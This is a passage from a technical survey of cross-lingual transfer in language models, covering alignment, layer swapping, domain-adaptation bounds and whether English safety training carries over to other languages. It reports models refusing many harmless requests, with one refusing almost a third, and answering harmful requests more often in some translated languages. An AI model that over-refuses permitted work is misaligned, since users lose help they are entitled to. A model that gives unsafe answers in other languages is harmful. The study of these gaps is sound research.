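where h_s is the average of the middle layer's vectors for a sentence, h_t is the same for its translation, sim is their cosine similarity, and v runs over all the candidate sentences in the batch. If the sentence is no closer to its translation than to any of 32 candidates, the loss is log 32, or about 3.5. It falls as the true translation stands out from the others. The researchers chose the middle layer because translations were already easiest to match there.

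The task training used five languages rather than English alone, because English-only training had done much worse in early tests. These are the slot-filling scores in languages without task data:

| | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 target languages, task training only | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| 15 target languages, with alignment | 61.7 | 55.3 |
| The five languages aligned with English, task training only | 51.7 | 41.6 |
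| The five languages aligned with English, with alignment | 55.5 | 46.5 |

Most of the benefit goes to the aligned languages. The other ten gained only about 0.4 points, and the languages that don't use the Latin alphabet gained 0.5. Some of the alignment data had only a few hundred sentence pairs per language, so the method is practical for languages with little text.

It is less clear that better alignment caused the improvement. The researchers tested how often they could find a sentence's translation from the model's internal vectors. For Llama, the success rate rose from 39.4 to 73.2 per cent, yet the task score rose by only 1.5 points. For Qwen, the success rate did not rise (20.9 per cent before and 20.5 after), but the task score improved slightly more than Llama's. This fits the earlier finding that alignment training makes representations more similar without reliably improving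 performance. On a task with longer texts, where the model had to list the names in a passage in a fixed format, Liu and Niehues found that scores rose by 0.5 points in the target languages but fell by 1.0 in the languages with task data.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

If fine-tuning on English damages what a model learned about other languages, a method that keeps the model closer to its pretrained state should help. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of penalty as in code-switching, but x′ is the original sentence with random noise added to its embeddings. The penalty discourages sharp changes in the model's answers, which the researchers argue also discourages large changes in its representations. A second version also limits how strongly the final classifier can amplify a small change.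 Neither version targets a particular surface feature or needs data in the target language.

On XNLI, the first version raised the average accuracy of the large XLM-R from 80.9 to 81.2 per cent and the second raised it to 81.4, over five runs. With the second version, English and the average of the other 14 languages both improved by 0.5 points, so the cross-lingual gap did not change, although Aghajanyan and colleagues had expected the method to be especially useful across languages. Accuracy on Swahili fell from 73.9 to 72.7 per cent. The method seems to make the classifier slightly better without making it depend less on English.

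### Separate weights for language and task

A more direct approach is to store what the model learns about a language separately from what it learns about a task. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) describes an early design by Pfeiffer and co-workers (2020), which stacks two adapters. The language adapter learns by predicting hidden words in raw text, and the task adapter learns from labelled examples in the source language. To perform the task in Swahili, a developer replaces the English language adapter with the Swahili one and keeps the task adapter. This separation is meant to make the task adapter learn less about English, because another component already handles it.

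*Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021) achieves a similar separation without extra components. The method fine-tunes one copy of a model for the task and another for the language, and finds the weights that changed most in each. It then repeats both rounds of training from the original model, this time changing only those weights, and adds the two sets of changes together:

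θ = θ_pretrained + δ_task + δ_language.

If each set covers a tenth of the weights and the two are unrelated, only one weight in a hundred belongs to both, so the changes are unlikely to interfere.

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, tried a simpler version of this on Llama 3.1, undoing the smaller changes without retraining. This did not work for mathematics, because they had to keep the changes to more than 70 per cent of the weights to preserve the improvement. Choosing changes by location worked better, and they could undo those in the first five and last two layers without losing the gain in mathematics. Since other research had found that these outer layers do most of the language-specific processing, the researchers replaced them with the corresponding layers of a model trained on the target language.

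### Layer swapping, step by step

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers. To build a model for mathematics in Swahili:

1. Fine-tune one copy on 30,000 to 40,000 English mathematics problems. This is the task expert.
2. Fine-tune another copy on a similar number of general requests and answers in Swahili, with no mathematics. This is the language expert.
3. Take the first three to five layers, and up to two of the last layers, from the language expert.
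4. Take the middle layers from the task expert. Where the two meet, one or two layers can be an average of both experts.
5. Average the two experts' token embeddings and output weights.

The new model needs no further training. Bandarkar and colleagues combined three task experts with three language experts in each language, which gives nine models. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, the test of grade-school mathematics:

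| Language | Untuned model (%) | Task expert alone (%) | All weights averaged (%) | Layers swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The task expert is what a developer gets from ordinary fine-tuning on English. Compared with it, swapping gains nearly 3 points each in Swahili and Telugu but loses 1.2 in Bengali and 4.2 in Japanese, so the average gain is zero. Choosing the best arrangement of layers for each language raises the average gain to 1 point, but that choice requires scores in the target language. The researchers suggest their Japanese expert was weak, because training had hardly improved its Japanese. They expect the method to help most in languages the model handles poorly.

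Mixing the English mathematics with the general Swahili data in one training run did almost as well, at 32.1 per cent. The best swapped model scored 36.4 per cent and the best mixed model 32.8. There were nine swapped models and only three mixed ones, so the best swapped model would tend to score higher even if the two methods were equally good. The paper nevertheless presents the difference as a higher ceiling for swapping.

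### A wider test of layer swapping

Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Aya Expanse) in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu:

| Fine-tuning | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| English mathematics | 19.6 |
| General data in the target language | 20.3 |
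| Both, mixed together | 20.4 |
| Both in one run, each changing its own part of the network | 21.0 |
| Each separately, then layers swapped | 21.5 |

Swapping ranks first, and the differences between methods are small but statistically significant on a rank-based test. Swapping beats mixing the data by 1.1 points, or fewer than three of the 250 problems. General data in the target language helped more than English mathematics did, which suggests that these models mainly lacked proficiency in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu rather than mathematical skill.

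Swapping beats the run in which each kind of data changes only its own part of the network, which is odd because in that run the two parts can adapt to each other. Bandarkar and Peng's results in English partly explain this. After training on mathematics, their four models averaged 80.1 per cent. Restoring the first six and last two layers to their original values afterwards gave 80.0, while freezing those layers from the start gave 79.7. Training seems to find slightly better weights when every layer can change, even if some of the changes are then discarded. Restoring most of the middle layers instead lowered accuracy to 78.9, close to the untuned models' 78.4. The improvement in mathematics therefore lies mostly in the middle of the network, which agrees with the reasoning behind the method.

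A stronger base model makes far more difference than any of these methods. GPT-OSS 20B scored 81.2 per cent in Swahili on the corrected version of the same test, whereas the swapped models averaged 26.7 per cent on the original. Layer swapping is therefore most relevant to small open models in languages their developers neglected.

Merging can also add a language to a model that already follows instructions. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) combined instruction-tuned models with models specialised in Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish. Benchmark and translation scores improved substantially, most of all for Basque, and the simplest ways of adding or averaging weights worked best overall. The merged models largely kept the ability to follow instructions, though this depended partly on the merge.

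### The remedies compared

The gains below are measured on the target languages and compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The results for mixed-language training, the noise penalty and the methods that act on word order come only from older encoders and mT5. Alignment and layer swapping also work in large language models, but those experiments used models from 2024, so none of the gains has been shown in a model released in 2025 or 2026.

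| Remedy | Feature it acts on | Data needed besides the task data | Gain (points) | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen position embeddings (Liu and colleagues) | Word order | None | 0.6 to 1.5 on labelling words; none in parsing | Older encoder (mBERT) |
| Target words treated in English order (Ji and colleagues) | Word order | Unlabelled English text | 0.7 in parsing, 0.9 in tagging | Older encoder (mBERT) |
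| Training on original and reordered English (Arviv and colleagues) | Word order | Parsed target-language sentences | −1.1 to 4.1 in parsing | Older encoder (XLM-R); mT5 on commands only |
| Target order as a side task (Li and colleagues) | Word order | Part-of-speech tags in the target language | 1.2 in parsing, 0.5 with automatic tags | Older encoder (mBERT) |
| Mixed-language sentences with a consistency penalty (Zheng and colleagues) | Tokens | Bilingual dictionaries | About 2 to 3 on inference | Older encoder (XLM-R) |
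| Noise penalty (Aghajanyan and colleagues) | None in particular | None | 0.5 on inference, the same as in English | Older encoder (XLM-R) |
| Alignment of the middle layer (Liu and Niehues) | Representation of whole sentences | Translated sentences | 1.5 to 1.8 on slot filling | Two language models of 2024 |
| Layer swapping (Bandarkar and Peng) | Language-specific processing in the outer layers | General requests and answers in the target language | 1.9 in mathematics; 1.1 over mixing the same data | Four language models of 2024 |

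## What does language transfer show about generalisation under distribution shift?

Moving a model from English to Turkish is one case of a general problem called domain adaptation. Similarly, a spam filter trained on one group of users has to work for a new user, and a tumour detector trained on tissue from some hospitals has to work on tissue from another. Researchers have proved theorems about when this can succeed and have tested it on thousands of models. Bajpai and colleagues treat languages as domains in this sense. The comparison helps explain several findings about languages, and translated tests make some of the general claims easier to check.

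### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in the target domain. For any model h in a set of possible models H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs that h gets wrong. λ is the combined error of the best single model for both domains, which means the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) for any model h* in H. The divergence d measures how much more two models can disagree in one domain than in the other:

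d = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|,

where P_S(h ≠ h′) is the share of source inputs on which h and h′ give different answers, and the maximum is over all pairs of models in H. (If researchers estimate d from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

The proof is short. Suppose h is wrong on 5 per cent of English sentences. The best joint model, h*, is wrong on 4 per cent in English and 6 per cent in Hindi, so λ is 10 per cent. The two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 9 per cent of English sentences. If half the divergence is 30 per cent, they disagree on at most 39 per cent of Hindi sentences. Since h* is wrong on 6 per cent of Hindi sentences, h is wrong on at most 45 per cent, which is 5 + 30 + 10. Ben-David and colleagues state the result for tasks with two possible answers, but this argument also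 works for tasks with more.

For languages, λ is often small. Wu and colleagues found that encoders fine-tuned on two languages did well in both. GPT-5 scored 99.6 per cent in English and 98.4 per cent in French on the corrected mathematics test, so λ is at most 2 per cent for any set of models that includes GPT-5.

The divergence is the difficult term. In the earlier toy example, one cue depends on position and the other on meaning, and the weight *a* on the position cue can be anything from 0 to 1. The models with a = 0.4 and a = 0.6 agree on every source-language sentence and disagree on every target-language sentence, so half the divergence is 100 per cent. λ is zero, because the model with a = 0.4 is always right in both languages. The bound on target error is therefore 100 per cent, which is uninformative. If the position cue reverses in only 30 per cent of target sentences, the bound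 falls to 30 per cent. The model with a = 0.6 has exactly that error, but the model with a = 0.4 still makes no errors. In this example, the divergence measures under-specification, meaning how much models that are equally good in the source language can differ in the target language.

The divergence is also very large between real languages with different scripts. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of d by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The fewer errors the classifier makes, the larger the divergence. A single character is usually enough to distinguish Bulgarian or Japanese from English. If H includes models that detect the script and change their answers accordingly, half the divergence is close to 100 per cent for both languages. Yet an mBERT tagger fine-tuned on English did well in Bulgarian and badly in Japanese, results that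 the bound allows but does not predict.

The bound is weak because it holds for every model in H, including one that is right in English and reverses all its answers in Bulgarian. Fine-tuning a multilingual encoder is very unlikely to produce that model. Whether transfer succeeds depends on which model training produces, which in turn depends on pretraining and the training procedure, neither of which appears in the formula.

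Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture of source and target examples. If the target error has weight α and the source error has weight 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most

(1 − α)(½d + λ).

The divergence therefore matters less as α grows. But with few target examples, a high α makes the result depend too much on which ones were sampled. In experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, an intermediate α worked better than using only source data, using only target data or weighting every example equally. This fits the finding that a few labelled examples in the target language help considerably.

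### How matching representations can increase the error

The bound suggests training a model to represent Thai and English text so similarly that no classifier can tell them apart. If the model also does well in English, the first two terms of the bound are small.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple example in which this goes wrong:

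- Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0. The right answer is "yes" above −½ and "no" below it.
- Target inputs are numbers spread evenly between 1 and 2. The right answer is "yes" below 1½ and "no" above it.

The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is right in both domains. Now add 1 to every source number and subtract 1 from every target number. Both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the right answer is "yes" in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any rule that is right about a number in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so

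ε_S + ε_T = 1.

Matching the representations removed the divergence between the source and target domains, but it raised λ, the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on the two domains, from 0 to 1. A model that is perfect in the source domain is then always wrong in the target domain, and a developer without target labels cannot detect this.

The same thing could happen with languages. Suppose an encoder represents each noun only by which side of the verb it is on, and the task is to find the subject. English puts the subject before the verb and the object after it, while a few languages do the reverse. Simple sentences with one noun on each side of the verb have identical representations in English and in those languages. On these sentences, a model that always finds the subject in English will always pick the object in the other languages.

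In the numerical example, subtracting every target number from 2 would match the source better than subtracting 1 from it. Both methods spread the target evenly between 0 and 1, but only subtracting from 2 puts the "yes" answers in the upper half, as in the source. Researchers can't tell which match is right from unlabelled data alone, but they can from pairs of inputs with the same meaning. Language researchers have such pairs in translated sentences, while researchers who work on other shifts usually have no equivalent. Even so, Liu and Niehues gained less than 2 points on average from aligning a model's representations of translated sentences.

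Matching representations must also cause errors if the right answers occur in different proportions. Suppose that half of a set of English reviews are negative, compared with 80 per cent of a Turkish set. A model that represents the two sets identically will call the same share of each negative. If it is perfect in English, it calls half the Turkish reviews negative, and so gets at least 30 per cent of them wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version,

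ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²,

which holds whenever d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. d_Y compares the right answers in the two domains and d_Z compares the representations. For the reviews, the formula guarantees a combined error of only 3.7 per cent, so it is far weaker than the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the tightest possible limit. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) nevertheless concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when the distributions of answers differ.

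On a translated test such as XNLI, the answers are the same in every language, so d_Y is zero and this theorem sets no limit. In text generation, the right output always differs between languages. This helps explain why Solovyev and colleagues' model wrote much worse Turkish summaries when they reduced the language information in its encoder.

Zhao and colleagues tested for the effect in models that recognise digits. They trained the models on one collection of images while making the representations of a second collection indistinguishable from those of the first. Accuracy on the second collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, although accuracy on the first kept improving. The collections contain the ten digits in different proportions, as the theorem requires, but some other form of overtraining could produce the same rise and fall.

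Matching can also align the wrong features. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that, on image tests with misleading backgrounds or colours, some adaptation methods did worse than ordinary training. It explains that matching the inputs often aligns backgrounds or colours instead of the objects the model should recognise.

### Is English word order a shortcut?

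*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), citing Geirhos and co-workers (2020), defines a shortcut as a correlation that holds only within the training distribution. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately created one. The researchers trained models to detect trucks and buses, and raised the share of white trucks from 75 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2 per cent, but the detection score for trucks fell by 21 per cent on a test set without the colour bias.

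English word order fits the definition, since it holds throughout the training data and fails elsewhere. But unlike the colour of a truck, which has nothing to do with its being a truck, English word order determines who did what to whom, so a parser that uses it has learned something true about English.

The remedy also differs. A researcher can add blue trucks to an image dataset by photographing more of them. Ordinary English rarely puts the object before the verb, so collecting more of it won't supply many examples of that order. The training data have to include another language or rearranged English sentences.

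It is less clear why training would favour such a cue when a more reliable one is available. In the toy example, nothing in the source-language data pushes the weight on position up or down. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why models rely on misleading features even in easy tasks, where a better feature would be enough. For linear classifiers, they trace this to two skews that a misleading correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. Something similar might push a model towards position when it trains on English, where the cues don't match perfectly, unlike in the toy example. Their experiments used altered image datasets, so this is only a conjecture about language.

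### Why source accuracy is sometimes a good guide

Target accuracy rises almost linearly with source accuracy across Bajpai and colleagues' twenty language models. The pattern is common outside language too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models and tested each on familiar data and on data from a different source. For 1,060 models that classify small photographs, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on a newly collected one with an R² of 0.997. For satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984. (They first rescaled the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0 and 100 per cent.)

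This seems to contradict Keung and colleagues, who found that English accuracy often predicted no better than chance whether a checkpoint had improved in another language. They compared checkpoints of one model rather than different models, but Miller and colleagues also tested their networks after every pass through the training data, and these checkpoints lay on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. The conflict therefore does not seem to be explained by source accuracy being useful only for comparing different models.

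The range of source accuracies explains most of the difference. Miller and colleagues' checkpoints include networks that had barely begun to learn, whereas Keung and colleagues' ten runs ended within a point of each other in English. In the invented numbers below, target accuracy is always source accuracy minus 15 points, plus a chance deviation. The deviations are the same in both groups:

| Deviation | Five models: source (%) | Five models: target (%) | Five checkpoints: source (%) | Five checkpoints: target (%) |
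|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 50 | 37 | 89.8 | 76.8 |
| −4 | 60 | 41 | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| +4 | 70 | 59 | 90.0 | 79.0 |
| −3 | 80 | 62 | 90.1 | 72.1 |
| +1 | 90 | 76 | 90.2 | 76.2 |

The correlation between source and target accuracy is 0.98 for the models and zero for the checkpoints. In general, if V is the variance of source accuracy and σ² is the variance of the deviations, a line with a slope of 1 has an expected R² of

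V / (V + σ²).

Here σ² is 9.2. V is 200 for the models and 0.02 for the checkpoints, which gives 0.96 and 0.002. English accuracy is therefore a reliable guide for choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but not between checkpoints that all score about 90.

A narrow range cannot fully explain the results of Keung and colleagues' experiment. English and Turkish accuracy moved in the same direction only 35 per cent of the time, whereas with a narrow range alone they would do so about half the time. Forgetting during fine-tuning may account for the difference.

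The size of the deviations also depends on the shift. Miller and colleagues found very large ones on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a new hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50 per cent (chance) and 95 per cent on the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it. Training on more strongly altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it. The spread for topic classification in French, where mBERT's scores ranged over 15 points with English accuracy almost constant, falls between those for Camelyon17 and the photographs. Under-specification therefore also occurs outside language, and its severity has to be measured for each shift.

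An overall trend can also hide cases in which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in existing tests in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Across 1,800 models that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays, accuracy on familiar hospitals correlated with accuracy on a new one at 0.86. But the researchers found 55,000 images, about three quarters of the new hospital's, on which the correlation was −0.60. In a test where models classify online comments as toxic or not, they also found a negative correlation on about half the comments.

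They chose these subsets to make the correlation negative, so some negative correlation was bound to appear in the models used for the search. The result is still informative because they measured the correlation on other models. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. A similar search on translated tests could show whether better English models do worse on some constructions despite the linear trend across languages. Objects before the verb would be good constructions to test, since the English-trained parser almost never labelled them correctly in Czech.

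### Do refusals learned in English hold in other languages?

Developers mostly use English examples to train language models to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. If the training fails in another language, an English test will not reveal it.

Toxic language gives an example of good transfer. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and trained models to make the non-toxic one more likely. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic:

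| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only their adapters, which contain less than 2 per cent of the weights. The training also made the text somewhat less fluent. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

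Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to neurons that respond to toxic prompts in several languages and become less active after the English training. Transfer was better for languages in which the model could match sentences with their English translations, so it seems to depend on representations that pretraining had already made similar across languages. The 17 languages include none with very little text, for which such representations are likely to be worse.

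For refusals, the evidence looks less favourable at first. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them to refuse again, with examples in English only or in 12 European languages. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models then answered harmfully:

| Refusal examples | 8B model, six high-resource languages | 8B model, six lower-resource languages | 70B model, six high-resource languages | 70B model, six lower-resource languages |
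|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

They conclude that training in English alone does not ensure safety in other languages. The larger model's results support this, since it still answered 19.8 per cent of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5 per cent in Slovak. The smaller model's results do not, because it did better in the lower-resource languages after English-only training than after training in all 12, though it also often stopped answering in the language of the question.

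The two studies reach opposite conclusions from similar numbers. English training removed about 92 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's harmful answers across the 12 languages, and about 92 per cent of the toxic cases in mGPT. Li and colleagues compare the result with no training and call it a success, while Krasnodębska and colleagues compare it with training in every language and call it insufficient. Both descriptions are fair, but a developer worried about rare but serious harm will care more about the harmful outputs that remain, about 8 per cent of the original number.

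The refusal experiment has two problems. First, the training set in 12 languages had 12 times as many examples as the English one, and the extra examples alone may explain why it worked better in the larger model. Second, the original Llama models already refused most harmful requests in these languages. Training on English may partly have restored an old behaviour in Slovak instead of carrying a new one over from English, so the results may overstate transfer.

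English was also a much better language to train on than some of the other languages. After training only on Latvian, the smaller model answered an average of 20.8 per cent of harmful requests across the 12 languages, and 35.0 per cent of those in English. After training only on English, it answered 6.2 per cent of those in Latvian.

### Unsafe answers in current open models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models in as many as 60 languages. The table gives results for six of them on versions of 200 harmful requests, and on harmless requests with similar wording:

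| Model | Unsafe answers, English (%) | Unsafe answers, translated (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |

Olmo is the clearest example of why English tests are not enough. Like GPT-OSS, it gave no unsafe answers to the 200 English requests, but it was far less safe than GPT-OSS in other languages. A model can be about equally safe in every language tested, as Qwen was. Llama was less safe in English than in translation, so English is not always the safest language.

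The translated requests also differ from the English originals in wording and detail, which may explain part of each gap in the rate of unsafe answers. On a second set of 500 requests, rewording alone changed that rate by up to 3.7 percentage points. Gemma's result reversed on this set, with 0.8 per cent unsafe answers in English and 3.2 per cent in translation. Small gaps in either direction are therefore weak evidence of an effect of language. Olmo's gap is too large to dismiss, and Olmo was also less safe in translation on the second set, with 10.7 per cent unsafe answers compared with 2.8 per cent in English.

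A model can have a low rate of unsafe answers because it refuses too many requests. GPT-OSS refused almost a third of the requests meant to be harmless. That figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with the "harmless" label in only 65 per cent of the cases they checked, compared with 91 per cent for the "harmful" label. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety training in English and five other languages. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced helpfulness more than in English, and in many of these cases it also gave less protection.

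Training on many languages can reduce unsafe answers. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on refusals and helpful answers in up to 44 languages, then trained it to prefer the better of its own answers. Unsafe answers fell from 21.5 to 2.9 per cent across the test languages. Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in the others, which agrees with results from multilingual training on other tasks. But the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent, and the model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 83.0 to 76.2. For the Apertus models, the same training reduced both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.

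All these rates come from open models. They are weak evidence about the closed models that most people use, whose developers may have done more safety training in other languages.

### Where the analogy fails

Pretraining data usually includes a great deal of text in the target language, so zero-shot transfer rarely tests a model on wholly unfamiliar inputs. Deshpande and colleagues' encoders transferred badly to a script that was absent from pretraining. Vision models show the same dependence on training data. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, seemed to handle drawings and other unfamiliar styles unusually well. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that when CLIP was trained only on natural photographs or only on artistic renditions, its ability to generalise fell to about the level of models trained on a much smaller collection of photographs.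 Good transfer to Hindi is therefore poor evidence that a model will handle situations unlike anything in its training.

Translation also preserves the right answer, apart from mistakes and cultural differences, but other shifts often change it. Ben-David and colleagues' spam filter works for a new user only if users generally agree about what is spam. If one person wants the newsletters that another marks as junk, no single rule suits both, so λ is large and removing surface features will not help. Tissue images from a new hospital are more like a new language, because the dyes and scanners change how a sample looks but not whether it contains a tumour.

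Safety training falls between these cases. A request for instructions to build a weapon is harmful in any language. But it can depend on the country whether a remark is an insult or whether a joke about a politician is dangerous. A translated test covers only the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of.

Differences between languages are also unusually regular, so a model can easily learn a new word order from labelled examples. A new hospital, by contrast, may differ from the old ones in its equipment, patients and records all at once, and to a different degree for each patient. Finally, a developer can list the languages that users speak and test the model in each before release, whereas many other shifts, such as a new disease or a new kind of fraud, become known only after the model is in use.
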